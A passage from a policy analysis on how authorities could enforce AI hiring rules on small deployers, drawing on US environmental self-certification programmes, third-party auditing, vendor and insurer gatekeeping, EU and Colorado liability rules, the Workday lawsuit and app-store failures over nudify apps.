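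## Self-certification checked by random inspection

It costs a court almost nothing to have lawyers sign a form confirming that they have read every case they cite. American environmental agencies have used signed forms to regulate whole industries of small firms, and they inspect a random sample of the firms to find out how far to trust the forms. Massachusetts began doing this in 1997 with its Environmental Results Program (ERP). EPA's *ERP States Produce Results* (2007) counted 18 states that had started such programmes, for dry cleaners, car repairers, printers, small feedlots and other businesses. Like small AI deployers, these firms matter little individually and are too numerous to inspect regularly, and many were unknown to regulators.

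### The seven steps

One cycle takes about three years.

1. Officials compile a list of every firm in the sector from public and commercial records.
2. Inspectors visit a random sample of the firms, usually 35 to 50, and record how each one does on a detailed checklist.
3. The agency and the trade associations write a plain-language workbook and run workshops.
4. Every firm receives a checklist that closely matches the inspectors' own. A responsible person answers each item and signs. A firm that admits a violation must state how and when it will correct it. Maine, according to its *Auto Body Environmental Results Program* report, allowed 30 days.
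5. Officials look for missing, inconsistent or suspicious forms and then telephone, advise, inspect or fine those firms.
6. Inspectors visit a new random sample, drawn from the whole sector and not only from the firms that certified.
7. The agency compares the two samples and decides whether to repeat the cycle, change its advice or move its inspectors elsewhere.

Officials estimate the sector's compliance rate only from the random inspections. They use the self-certification forms to teach owners the rules and to choose firms for follow-up. In Massachusetts, 63% of the inspections that officials targeted using the forms led to enforcement action, compared with 42% of random inspections.

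The first step, listing the businesses, can show a regulator that a sector is much larger than its records suggest. Massachusetts had about 30 dry cleaners in its database before it compiled a proper list, and around 600 afterwards. The number of listed printers rose from about 250 to 1,000, and of photo processors from about 100 to 500. Until then, about 19 in every 20 dry cleaners had no chance of a planned visit, however often inspectors went to the other 30.

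### What a small sample can measure

Suppose that inspectors visit n randomly chosen firms and find that a share s of them comply. In about 95 samples out of 100, the true rate for the sector will lie within this distance of s:

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

With 100 visits and a compliance rate near 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points. The size of the sector makes little difference unless inspectors visit a large part of it. The margin is 9.6 points in a sector of 2,000 firms and 9.8 points in one of 200,000. For a margin of 12 points, the EPA calculates that a state needs 50 visits in a sector of 200 firms, 64 in one of 2,000 and 66 in one of 20,000. An authority overseeing very many deployers can therefore measure their compliance with about as many visits as one overseeing a few thousand.

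Measuring a change is harder because both samples contain error. With n visits in each round, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

With 50 visits a round, the margin of error is 19.6 points, so a state could barely distinguish a 20-point improvement from luck. Distinguishing a 5-point improvement would take about 770 visits a round. These figures are optimistic, because a real change as large as the margin would be detected only half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the state would need about 100 visits a round for a 20-point change and 1,570 for a 5-point one.

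### Results

Six states had completed at least one cycle by 2007, and their average gains ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. The table lists some of these results alongside later ones from *Michigan Environmental Results Program for the Dry Cleaning Sector* (Ostrowski, 2009), *Colorado's ERP Program* (Schieffelin, 2012), and *Region 5 Autobody ERP Results* (Lesjak Bashel, 2013).

| Programme | Certification | Change between random samples |
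|---|---|---|
| Delaware body shops | Voluntary | Average gain of 30 points; 13 of 19 indicators significantly better |
| Rhode Island body shops | Voluntary; 47% certified | Average gain of 21 points; 7 of 24 significantly better |
| Maine body shops | Voluntary | Average gain of 10 points; 3 of 22 significantly better |
| Florida car repairers | Mandatory | Average gain of 7 points; 7 of 17 significantly better |
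| Massachusetts dry cleaners | Mandatory | Average gain of 5 points; none of 15 significantly better |
| Michigan dry cleaners | Voluntary; 58% certified | 2 of 7 key indicators significantly better |
| Colorado small producers of hazardous waste | Mandatory | Fully compliant firms rose from 26% to 90% in three years |
| Body shops in six Midwestern states | 22.5% of forms returned | Average compliance score up 24 points out of 100 |

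Chance cannot explain the results up to 2007. Of the 135 indicators that the six states tracked in eight programmes, 33 improved significantly and none became significantly worse. If nothing had really changed, about three would have shown a significant improvement and about three a significant decline.

Rhode Island offered body shops help and a chance to correct violations without fear of a penalty, and told them that non-participants were more likely to be inspected. Of 367 shops, 47% certified. *Compliance Assistance* (Gagnon and Enander, 2017) reports that the traditional approach had reached fewer than 5%. The share of shops using methylene chloride, a dangerous paint stripper, fell from 33% to 5%. Inspectors sampled both certified and uncertified shops, so volunteers, who are probably more conscientious than other owners, did not inflate the result.

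Michigan's programme had larger samples, with 262 dry cleaners before certification and 272 after. Its inspectors already visited every dry cleaner once a year to check air pollution rules, and Ostrowski found no significant change in the three key air indicators. Inspectors had rarely checked waste or wastewater, and several practices in those areas improved. The share of firms that trained staff to handle waste rose by 19 percentage points, and the share with proper shipping documents rose by 8. Certification seems to add most where there has been little or no inspection, as is the case for nearly all AI deployers.

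The most striking results come from Colorado, which in 2007 made an annual checklist compulsory for its 650 or so small waste producers. Inspectors had been visiting about 15% of them each year without measurably raising compliance. Officials had also tried mass mailings, which Schieffelin, one of the officials, says "failed miserably", and training, which firms liked but which had no measurable effect. The share of firms that met every requirement was 26% in 2008, 66% in 2009, 65% in 2010 and 90% in 2011. *Colorado's Hazardous Waste Small Quantity Generator (SQG) Self-Certification Program*, by the officials Schieffelin, Stewart and Williams, gives 32% for 2008. From either starting point, the rise is far larger than the sampling error. But Colorado also sent checklists to dry cleaners, and the share that met all the air rules stayed between 47% and 63% from 2009 to 2011.

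### What firms certified and what inspectors found

Almost every Michigan dry cleaner that returned a form claimed to comply with almost everything.

| Requirement | Firms that certified compliance | Firms that inspectors found compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a monthly log of solvent purchases | 98.7% | 62.7% |
| Checks machines regularly for leaks | 98.3% | 75.8% |
| Keeps waste containers closed and in good condition | 100% | 94.5% |

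The two columns cover different firms, since inspectors also visited firms that had not certified, and most of a year passed between the forms and the visits. These differences probably do not explain the whole gap. If all the certifying firms' reports of keeping a log were true, only 13% of the remaining firms could have been keeping one. Some owners may have misread the questions or feared a penalty. One owner telephoned to ask whether the form was compulsory, learned that it was not, and decided not to return it because of a suspected violation.

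Overall agreement between firms and inspectors can be misleading. In the answers that Schieffelin lists for Colorado in 2008, firms and inspectors agreed about 92% of the time, mostly that the firm complied. But inspectors marked 85 answers as violations, and firms had admitted only one of them. The 85 would exclude any faults that firms admitted and fixed before the visit, so the comparison overstates dishonesty. Still, it shows that a form reporting no violations is weak evidence of compliance. In Florida, inspectors found that 74% of the car repairers they sampled were breaking at least one rule they had certified they met, though none of the discrepancies concerned serious violations. The share of fully accurate forms rose by 14 percentage points in the next round.

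Firms admitted far more violations where the state had promised leniency. In Rhode Island, 20% of all body shops reported a violation and submitted a plan to correct it, and in Maine 34% did. When a firm honestly answers "no" to a question about compliance, the authority learns that the firm needs help and is asking for it, which random visits cannot reveal cheaply.

### Whether certification caused the gains

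None of these programmes had a control group. Consultants examined the body shop programmes in Delaware, Maine and Rhode Island for EPA's *Evaluation of Three Environmental Results Programs (ERPs)* (2009) and could not separate the programmes' effects from other changes. Delaware had introduced a new permit alongside its programme, and Rhode Island had tied certification to licence renewal.

The effect of self-certification is even harder to isolate in the Midwest. A federal rule requiring painters to have training took effect for existing shops in January 2011, while the programme was under way, and the share of shops with trained painters rose from 50% to 81%. State advisers made the early visits and federal inspectors made the later ones, and the two groups may have judged shops differently. Firms returned fewer than a quarter of the self-certification forms, so signing them can hardly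 explain most of the improvement. Officials in several states thought that shops took the rule seriously because they knew federal inspectors were coming.

The EPA ran one randomised trial with body shops. The plan in EPA's *Information Collection Request* was to randomly assign several hundred shops in eastern Massachusetts to receive help or to wait. The help consisted of mailings, workshops, webinars and site visits in 2009 and 2010. The EPA (2012) found no evidence that it improved the sector in the short term. In a weaker, non-randomised comparison about a year later, shops that had been offered help did better on three of 17 measures.

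This trial tested the workbook and workshops without a signed checklist, so it does not show that the full programme fails. Fewer than a fifth of the shops took up a workshop, webinar or visit, and many already complied, which left little room for improvement. But the result makes it less likely that advice alone produced the large gains elsewhere, and it fits Colorado's experience with mailings and training. Those gains may also have come from the signature, the prospect of a check or new rules introduced at the same time, and no study has separated these effects.

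Certification may be cheaper than inspection even if it does no better. The EPA's 2007 report compares Massachusetts with Michigan before Michigan adopted certification, when its inspectors visited every dry cleaner annually. Average compliance on six shared indicators was 82% in both states, and Massachusetts used about half as many staff, adjusted for the number of firms. However, the Massachusetts sample had only 25 firms, so each of its rates could be off by about 15 percentage points.

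The programmes were costly to start. Delaware and Maine spent between $800 and $2,000 per body shop on one cycle, while Rhode Island spent $200 to $350 per shop per cycle over two cycles. Two of these three states stopped because they could not find lasting funding. Massachusetts charges each dry cleaner $500 a year, according to *Dry Cleaner Environmental Results Program* (2014) by MassDEP, the state's environment department. MassDEP still requires annual certification from dry cleaners that use the solvent perchloroethylene.

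### Why a signature might change behaviour

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that an authority can, without weakening deterrence, offer a lower fine to firms that admit violations. A violator that stays silent expects to lose p × F, the probability of being caught times the fine. If the fine for admitting the violation is just below that amount, the firm will admit it. The authority then saves the cost of investigating that firm and can concentrate on the silent ones, while the firm avoids the risk of a much larger fine.

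The 20-person recruitment agency faces an expected penalty of €600 at a 1% chance of detection, so staying silent would be cheaper if the fine for admitting non-compliance were higher than that. The option to self-report would not persuade the agency to spend €6,000 a year on compliance, because self-reporting preserves existing deterrence without adding any.

A false signature can carry its own penalty, such as the AI Act's fine of up to €20,000 for an agency of this size that misleads an authority. If inspectors always discovered the lie along with the violation, the full fine would raise the agency's expected penalty from €600 to €800. That is still far below €6,000, so an owner who cared only about money would sign falsely.

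The form's other effects probably matter more. An authority can see at once that a firm has not returned its form, so the chance of detecting a missing form is close to 100%, and even a small fine should bring in most forms. The Massachusetts rules on *Environmental Results Program Certification* make it a violation to fail to certify on time or to submit a false or incomplete statement. Owners also have to read the duties to fill in the form, even dishonestly, which deals with the many violations that come from ignorance.

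Signing also removes a firm's excuse that it did not know its duties. The cure period in Colorado's AI law excludes knowing violations, so a firm that had signed a checklist naming each duty could hardly claim it. If the attorney general could otherwise prove knowledge in only half of cases, the signature would halve the chance of detection needed to deter the agency.

Personal liability could reach owners whose firms cannot pay penalties. The person who signs Colorado's hazardous waste form acknowledges "possible fines and imprisonment" for wilfully submitting false information, and closing the company would not end that liability. Colorado also warns dry cleaners that it will treat violations as more serious if inspectors find them after a firm has certified (*Hazardous Waste Program 2025 Regulations Applicable to Dry Cleaners Self-Certification Checklist*, 2025). This strengthens the incentive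 to comply, but it may discourage firms from certifying where the form is voluntary.

The EPA applies much of Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning in its audit policy, which dates from 1995. A firm that finds a violation through a systematic internal audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60, can avoid all of the part of the penalty based on the violation's gravity. Without a systematic audit, that part is reduced by 75%. The EPA can still recover what the firm gained by not complying, and it excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. The firm must also report the violation before the EPA would have found it anyway, whereas a firm with a cure period can wait for a notice.

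A yearly form limits how much firms can gain by delaying compliance, even if admitting a violation carries no penalty. Within 12 months, a firm has to comply, admit the violation or lie, so without lying it can save at most one year's compliance cost. The authority would have to check that firms carry out their plans to fix the violations they admit, or the same firm could admit the same violation every year.

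### Auditors whom the firm does not choose

If an authority has too few inspectors to check the forms, it could require firms to hire private auditors. An experiment in Gujarat, the Indian state that also tested random pollution inspections, shows what can go wrong and how to correct it. The state required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported high emissions risked losing the client.

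*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept the old arrangement.

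Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most.

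New York City's bias audits have the same weakness as the old Gujarat system, because the employer hires the auditor. An AI authority could instead collect a fee from each deployer, assign auditors at random and repeat a few audits itself. Checking the audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could measure the same chimney again. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a consultant properly oversees a ranking tool, so a different result on the second audit might reflect a difference of opinion rather than corruption.

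### A version for AI hiring tools

Suppose that a country has 2,000 recruitment agencies. The company register lists them all, and the first question on the self-certification form can identify the agencies that use AI. Mailing the form would cost little, since Michigan spent about $7 per dry cleaner on printing and postage. The authority would need a legal power to demand answers. Stewart (2022), who supervised compliance in Colorado's hazardous waste programme, gives a list of keys to success, and the first is a regulation that makes the checklist compulsory.

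Stewart also thinks the design suits sectors where compliance "looks the same" everywhere. Notices and explanations to applicants fit that description well, unlike human oversight. Michigan's results suggest asking for dates and numbers that an inspector can check, because nearly everyone answers "yes" when asked whether they keep a log.

| Subject | What the agency states | How an inspector checks it |
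|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Whether software scores, ranks or filters applicants, and the product and version | Reads supplier invoices and watches a consultant handle a live vacancy |
| Notice to applicants | The date it first appeared, with a copy | Starts a test application |
| Explanations after rejection (Colorado) | Rejections and explanations last month | Picks 20 rejections at random and asks for the letters |
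| Human oversight (EU) | Who oversees the tool, their training, and how often they departed from its ranking last month | Compares the figure with the logs and asks the overseer to explain some decisions |
| Records | The date of the oldest stored log | Opens it |

An agency that explained only 80% of its rejections would have about a 1% chance of passing a check of just 20.

For small deployers, questions about conduct are simpler and safer than test scores for the tool itself, such as minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper about developers, shows how a list of pass marks can fail. Suppose a tool must be at least 80% accurate for both men and women. One tool scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends each applicant to one of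 them at random averages 82.5% for each group and passes. Singh and colleagues prove that when such mixtures are possible, no system of rewards and fees based on these test results can attract every compliant developer and deter every non-compliant one.

Suppose 300 agencies report using a ranking tool, 1,100 report that they do not, and 600 do not reply. By visiting 100 of the 300 declared users, inspectors could estimate the compliance rate in that group to within about 8 percentage points. They should also check a random sample of the 1,100 that reported no tool. If they examined 60 and found no hidden tool, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% were hiding one, which could still mean some 50 agencies. The 600 that did not reply would get a reminder, then a small fine, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those that still did not answer. An annual fee of €500 from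 the 300 declared users would raise €150,000, enough for 75 inspections at €2,000 each, but it would give agencies a reason not to declare.

The authority could learn more than the American states did if it sent the form to a randomly chosen half of the agencies a year before the others. Comparing the two halves after that year would separate the form's effect from other changes that affected both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, inspectors would need to examine about 100 deployers in each half. If one agency in five uses a ranking tool, finding that many deployers would require contacting about 500 agencies in each half, mostly for a short remote check of what software they use.

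The most likely failure is that an owner falsely answers the opening question by denying any use of AI. The owner then avoids every later item, and an outsider would find the lie hard to disprove. Dry cleaners, by contrast, could not plausibly deny having a dry-cleaning machine. An agency's signed statement may also become out of date when the supplier updates the tool, so the form would have to require a new statement after any major change. And an owner could have a chatbot fill in the whole form without reading it, and would then learn much less about the law.

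A self-certification program may run out of money, as happened in two of the three states the EPA evaluated. Michigan's single cycle cost about $309,000 over four years, including software. That is more than six times what Colorado has set aside for the first budget year of its AI law. Officials also need to be able to list the businesses in a sector. They could list recruitment agencies, letting agents and lenders, but those lists would miss a furniture shop that uses AI to rank applicants for two jobs a year.

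## Reaching small deployers through vendors, platforms and insurers

No official list would show that a furniture shop uses AI to rank applicants for two jobs a year, but the shop's software vendor has its name, address and bank details. An authority can ask an intermediary like this vendor who its customers are, or make it responsible for some of what those customers do.

Vendors' customer lists alone would make inspection much cheaper. On the earlier figures, an inspector who picks recruitment agencies at random spends €40,000 to find one deployer. An inspector with a vendor's list should find one on the first visit. EU product-safety law lets national authorities ask suppliers about their distribution networks, though a vendor might dispute whether this covers subscribers' names.

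### How one order can correct thousands of uses

Suppose that the EU's high-risk duties are in force and that a ranking tool deletes its logs after 30 days, although deployers must keep the logs they control for six months. The vendor has 2,000 customers, and 90% of them have never changed the setting. If an authority orders the vendor to change the default, one update corrects 1,800 firms. In general,

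uses corrected = customers × share whose violation comes from the product × share that the change corrects

If investigating the vendor costs €100,000, each correction costs about €56. The same money would pay for 50 visits to deployers at €2,000 each. If half of the violators visited then complied, the visits would correct about 22 firms, at over €4,000 each. On these figures, investigating the vendor costs less per correction once it has more than 25 customers.

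The saving from investigating vendors instead of deployers depends on how concentrated the vendor market is. If ten vendors supplied 8,000 of a country's 10,000 deployers, investigating all ten would cost €1 million. If 200 vendors had 50 customers each, investigating every vendor would cost €20 million, as much as visiting every deployer.

Customer numbers can also overstate a vendor's reach. More than 11,500 organisations use personnel software from the American company Workday, according to court filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). But each customer decides whether to switch on the AI screening features. Of roughly 600 employers that job applicants described in a lawsuit against Workday, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features.

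### When to make a third party responsible

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) sets four conditions for holding third parties liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from but might be able to prevent, such as fraud by an accountant's client. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct, and the third party must lack enough reason of its own to prevent it. The third party must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost, and to prevent it reliably even when the wrongdoer would rather deal with somebody else.

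Ordinary penalties fail against many small deployers because authorities rarely find them and they often cannot pay. The table applies the more practical conditions to four kinds of intermediary.

| Intermediary | Can it detect violations? | Can it prevent them cheaply? | Can deployers avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool vendor | It knows the product's settings, but may have no access to customers' data | Yes for notices, logs and defaults; no for careless use | By switching to another vendor or a general chatbot |
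| App store | It reviews each app, but a developer can hide a feature or add it later | Yes, by removing the app | By using websites, as most hiring tools do |
| Model provider | It can scan requests and outputs, but cannot tell whether a firm has notified applicants | Yes for content it can recognise | By using another model, including one they run themselves |
| Insurer | It mostly relies on what the firm states, until somebody claims | Partly, by setting conditions for cover | By going without insurance, unless the law requires it |

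The intermediary's motives can defeat a scheme that looks good on the other conditions. American law makes employers check that new staff are allowed to work, but an employer that wants cheap labour gains little by checking closely. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* (2006) describes the effort to enlist employers in immigration enforcement as a "chronic failure". A tool vendor that policed its customers strictly could likewise lose them to a laxer competitor, so a duty to police customers has to bind all the main vendors at once.

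Insurers have a better motive, since they pay when a client's misconduct leads to a claim. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, gives this as a reason why insurers monitor whether clients obey the law. But the motive extends only to losses that the insurer covers. Rejected applicants cannot sue under Colorado's AI act, so failing to give them an explanation would not lead to a claim from them under that act. A discrimination suit might lead to a claim, so the insurer has more reason to ask about bias than about explanations.

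The premiums are also small. If the 20-person recruitment agency pays €1,000 a year for liability cover, its insurer cannot spend €2,000 on a visit and will probably send a questionnaire instead. The insurer cannot learn much from the agency's own claims record either, because one small firm may go decades without a claim. It could charge every agency that uses a ranking tool the same premium, but then no agency could lower its premium by using the tool more carefully. None of the AI laws described earlier requires deployers to buy insurance, and insurers remain the least tested of these intermediaries.

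### How EU law divides duties between vendor and deployer

The AI Act puts most duties for high-risk systems on the developer, which is usually also the vendor. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by Kaminski and Selbst, traces this to EU product safety law, which covers goods such as lifts and toys. Under that law, manufacturers assess their products before selling them because they know the designs best.

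EU data protection regulators objected to an early draft because the deployer is sometimes the one who should deal with the risk. Legislators responded by requiring some deployers to assess, before first using a system, how it might affect people's fundamental rights. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not the recruitment agency.

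Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new, high-risk purpose. The original vendor then no longer has the provider's duties for that system, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The vendor does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency that ranks applicants with a chatbot whose terms prohibit this could therefore take on the provider's duties without any right to the chatbot company's help.

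Even changing ordinary settings can make it unclear whether a deployer has become a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE with input from members such as Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer whose tool was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to judge staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably modified the tool substantially and become a provider. The answer is less clear if the retailer only changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page.

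Schnurr points out that vendors can choose how broadly to define their original assessment of a tool. A broad assessment costs the vendor more but lets customers adjust the tool safely. If the assessment is narrow, customers have to carry out a new one whenever they go beyond it, which a firm of 20 people can hardly do.

### How Colorado allocates fault

Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect, would have made developers and deployers jointly liable, so a claimant could have collected the whole sum from either. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon explains in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) that the replacement divides liability by fault. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or contracted for.

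Whether the vendor is jointly liable matters most when the deployer cannot pay its share of the damages. Suppose a court finds the agency and its vendor equally at fault for $500,000 of harm. The agency owes $250,000 but has only $150,000. Under joint liability, the claimant could recover the missing $100,000 from the vendor, which would give the vendor a reason to watch its financially weakest customers. If each party were liable only for its own share, the claimant would not recover the $100,000, and the vendor would have less reason to watch those customers.

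The act also voids contract terms that shift liability for violations to the other party. A large vendor therefore cannot use its standard terms to make a small customer pay for the vendor's violations. But it also cannot attract customers by promising to cover their liability, which would have given it a strong interest in their compliance.

### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law offers another way to reach vendors, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of it. According to the lawsuit, Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening features, and every application failed. Mobley and three other named applicants accuse Workday of discriminating by age, race, sex and disability. No court has yet decided whether the features discriminate.

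In July 2024, the court let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes how the court compared Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, its maker takes no part in the decision, whereas Workday's tools allegedly took part by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

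In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. The group includes only people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, not those rejected solely on criteria that an employer chose. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). At a hearing that month, the judge doubted Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws do not apply to it, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

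On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the applicants' request for a full class action, which could cover millions of people. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, and that employers made the decisions. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The rulings on evidence may matter as much to regulators as the outcome. The applicants wanted employers' data on everyone who applied, but the court refused to make Workday produce it. The data is stored on Workday's servers, in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely accessing. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one tool confidential, because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice.

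A vendor can therefore run the software behind thousands of decisions and still not meet Kraakman's condition on detection, partly because of contracts it wrote. The spreadsheet comparison may even encourage vendors to leave more choices to customers, since a vendor is safer when its tool only applies the customer's criteria. An authority would need a clear legal power to make vendors test their tools on customers' data and report the results.

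### Protective frames on tractors

An older example of a duty placed on suppliers comes from workplace safety. A tractor that rolls over can crush its driver, and a steel frame around the seat usually prevents this. Inspectors cannot watch thousands of farmers drive on slopes. In 1959, Sweden instead required a frame on every new tractor, which put the duty on a small number of manufacturers and importers. It later extended the rule to older machines. Deaths from rollovers, relative to the number of tractors, fell by more than 95% over the three decades after 1959, according to the researcher Bengt Springfeldt.

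There was no comparison group for Sweden, and other changes on farms may have helped. But the frame's effect is direct and well understood, and few measures aimed at small workplaces have had an effect this large.

The rule took so long to work because tractors last for decades. American manufacturers didn't agree to fit frames to most new farm tractors until 1985, and about half of the tractors in use still lacked one in the early 2000s. A software vendor could update every customer's copy in a day. Much of the delay for AI comes instead from the law, because the EU exempts tools sold before December 2027 until their design changes significantly.

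### Apps that make sexual images of real people

App stores have been less successful at stopping "nudify" apps, which use AI to make nude images of real people without their consent. Apple and Google both prohibit such apps, can easily remove one, and control how most people install software on their phones. Investigators still kept finding more of them throughout 2026.

| Month in 2026 | What investigators found | What the stores did |
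|---|---|---|
| January | 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's | Each removed more than two dozen |
| April | About 40% of the apps in top search results could undress women | Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven |
| July | 13 apps named in a San Francisco legal demand | Apple removed several |
| October | 135 apps that a 13-year-old's account could download | Google suspended offending apps; Apple tightened its rules |
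| November | A network of more than 400 disguised apps and websites | Apple removed 19 apps |

The January count comes from Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), which also reports more than 705 million combined downloads for the apps. Reports differ slightly on how many apps Apple then removed. ForkLog, citing CNBC, reports that Apple removed 28 and later restored two, while Android Authority reports 25 removals by Apple and 31 by Google.

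Three months later, the same watchdog group searched both stores for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google's could undress women in photos. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps. Three apps from the January report appeared again in Google's results. Two no longer produced nudes but still put women in bikinis.

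San Francisco's city attorney sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google in July (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed AI apps that can digitally undress people (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

By October, the stores were blocking searches for "nudify" and several similar words, but more innocent terms still led to offending apps. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found that age ratings relied on developers' own descriptions, and that apps already installed on its test phones kept working after the stores removed them. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) reports that the apps in the November network looked like ordinary tools and revealed their real function only after installation.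 AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps that had hidden the feature from its reviewers. Sherman (2026), who campaigns against nudify apps, writes in the opinion piece *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that offending apps were still on sale in both stores in December.

These counts cannot show whether the problem grew, because the October search used twice as many terms as the April one and tested more results for each. Nor do they give the rate at which removed apps came back under new names. They do show that removing the apps on an outsider's list did not keep the stores clear for long. A simple formula suggests why:

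offending apps on sale = new ones per month × average months before removal

If 20 offending apps reach the app stores each month and each lasts six months, about 120 are on sale at any time. If the stores remove 60 at once, new ones keep arriving at the same rate, and the total climbs back to about 90 within four months. If the stores instead found each app in three months rather than six, the total would settle at 60. An authority should therefore judge a store by how quickly it finds new offending apps, not by how many it removes after a complaint.

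The app stores failed mostly because they didn't detect violations. They review an app before release, but a developer can hide a feature or add it later, which Apple calls "bait-and-switch". The stores also had mixed motives, since they take up to 30% of what users pay inside apps. Hiring software should be easier to police, because its vendors are known, have long contracts and sell to customers who want to obey the law.

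One app in the April test shows how much a model's supplier can affect the apps built on it. The app's developer, in Tokyo, used xAI's model Grok to generate images, and the app produced a topless picture on request. Grok's own app refused similar requests. The developer told investigators that they "had no idea" the model could do this, and tightened the settings. If xAI had applied its own app's limits to every business customer by default, it could have corrected this app and any others like it without finding them first.

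### What vendors cannot control

A vendor can change its product, but much of the harm comes from how the deployer uses it. Some tractors have protective frames that fold to fit under low barn roofs, and a driver who leaves the frame folded has no protection if the tractor rolls over. Similarly, a consultant at the agency can set a cut-off that excludes good applicants, or approve every ranking without reading the applications.

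Vendors can reduce such misuse by making the lawful choice the default. A ranking tool could show applicants the required notice before it scores them, draft the explanation that follows a rejection, and keep logs for as long as the law requires. This would help owners who don't know the law and those who can't comply with it alone. It would not stop an owner who expects to profit from breaking the law, but the tool could record who turned off the notice and when. In Colorado, that record could help prove a knowing violation, and the agency would then lose its right to correct the violation without a penalty.

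Human oversight is harder to build into a tool. The tool could require the consultant to open each application before rejecting it, but a consultant in a hurry will click through 190 applications without reading them.

Vendors can also use contracts to make deployers comply. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), describes how American regulators already require large firms to include in their contracts a right to inspect other businesses, and to act on any violations they find. An AI vendor's terms could require customers to leave notices on and allow the vendor to suspend those that refuse. Article 25 lets the EU's AI Office publish free model contract terms, but these would cover a vendor's dealings with its own suppliers, not with deployers.

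### Open-weight models and lost customers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the company that released it cannot then change a setting or cut off a user. The AI Act also does not require publishers of free, open-source components, other than general-purpose models, to agree terms of assistance with vendors that use them. But a firm of 20 people is unlikely to set up such a model itself. It will more often buy a product built on one, and that product has a vendor. Firms with some technical skill and people who deliberately seek a model without safeguards are the hardest to reach through suppliers.

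Vendors may also pass on their costs. If compliance costs €500,000 a year, a vendor with 2,000 customers needs another €250 from each, far less than the €6,000 the agency would spend complying alone. A vendor with 50 customers would need €10,000 from each and would probably leave the market. Duties on vendors therefore favour large ones. This may suit an authority that wants fewer companies to watch, but it leaves deployers with less choice.

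Requiring vendors to monitor each customer is riskier for small firms than requiring vendors to design the product well. If a yearly check costs the vendor €400 and the agency's subscription brings in only €300, the vendor will drop the agency. The agency might then turn to a general chatbot, with no built-in notice and perhaps no right to help from its developer. There seems to be little evidence on how often AI vendors would drop customers for this reason. An authority can reduce the risk by putting most of the duty on the product, where the cost barely rises with each new customer, and checking a small sample of customers itself.

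### Appeals against private decisions

A vendor or platform that enforces the law also interprets it. Van Loo warns that badly designed schemes of this kind create "unaccountable authority". The app stores have already had to settle disputed cases. One developer told the Tech Transparency Project that swimwear is not sexual content, and another said Google had investigated its app and found that it complied with every policy. Apple restored two apps it had removed, which suggests that some removals need review.

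A wrongful suspension could hurt the recruitment agency more than a fine would. If its vendor cut off the tool while it was filling 30 vacancies, the agency could lose clients within days, long before a court looked at the contract. A vendor that fears liability for its customers' violations also has reason to suspend them too readily, because a wrongful suspension does the vendor little harm.

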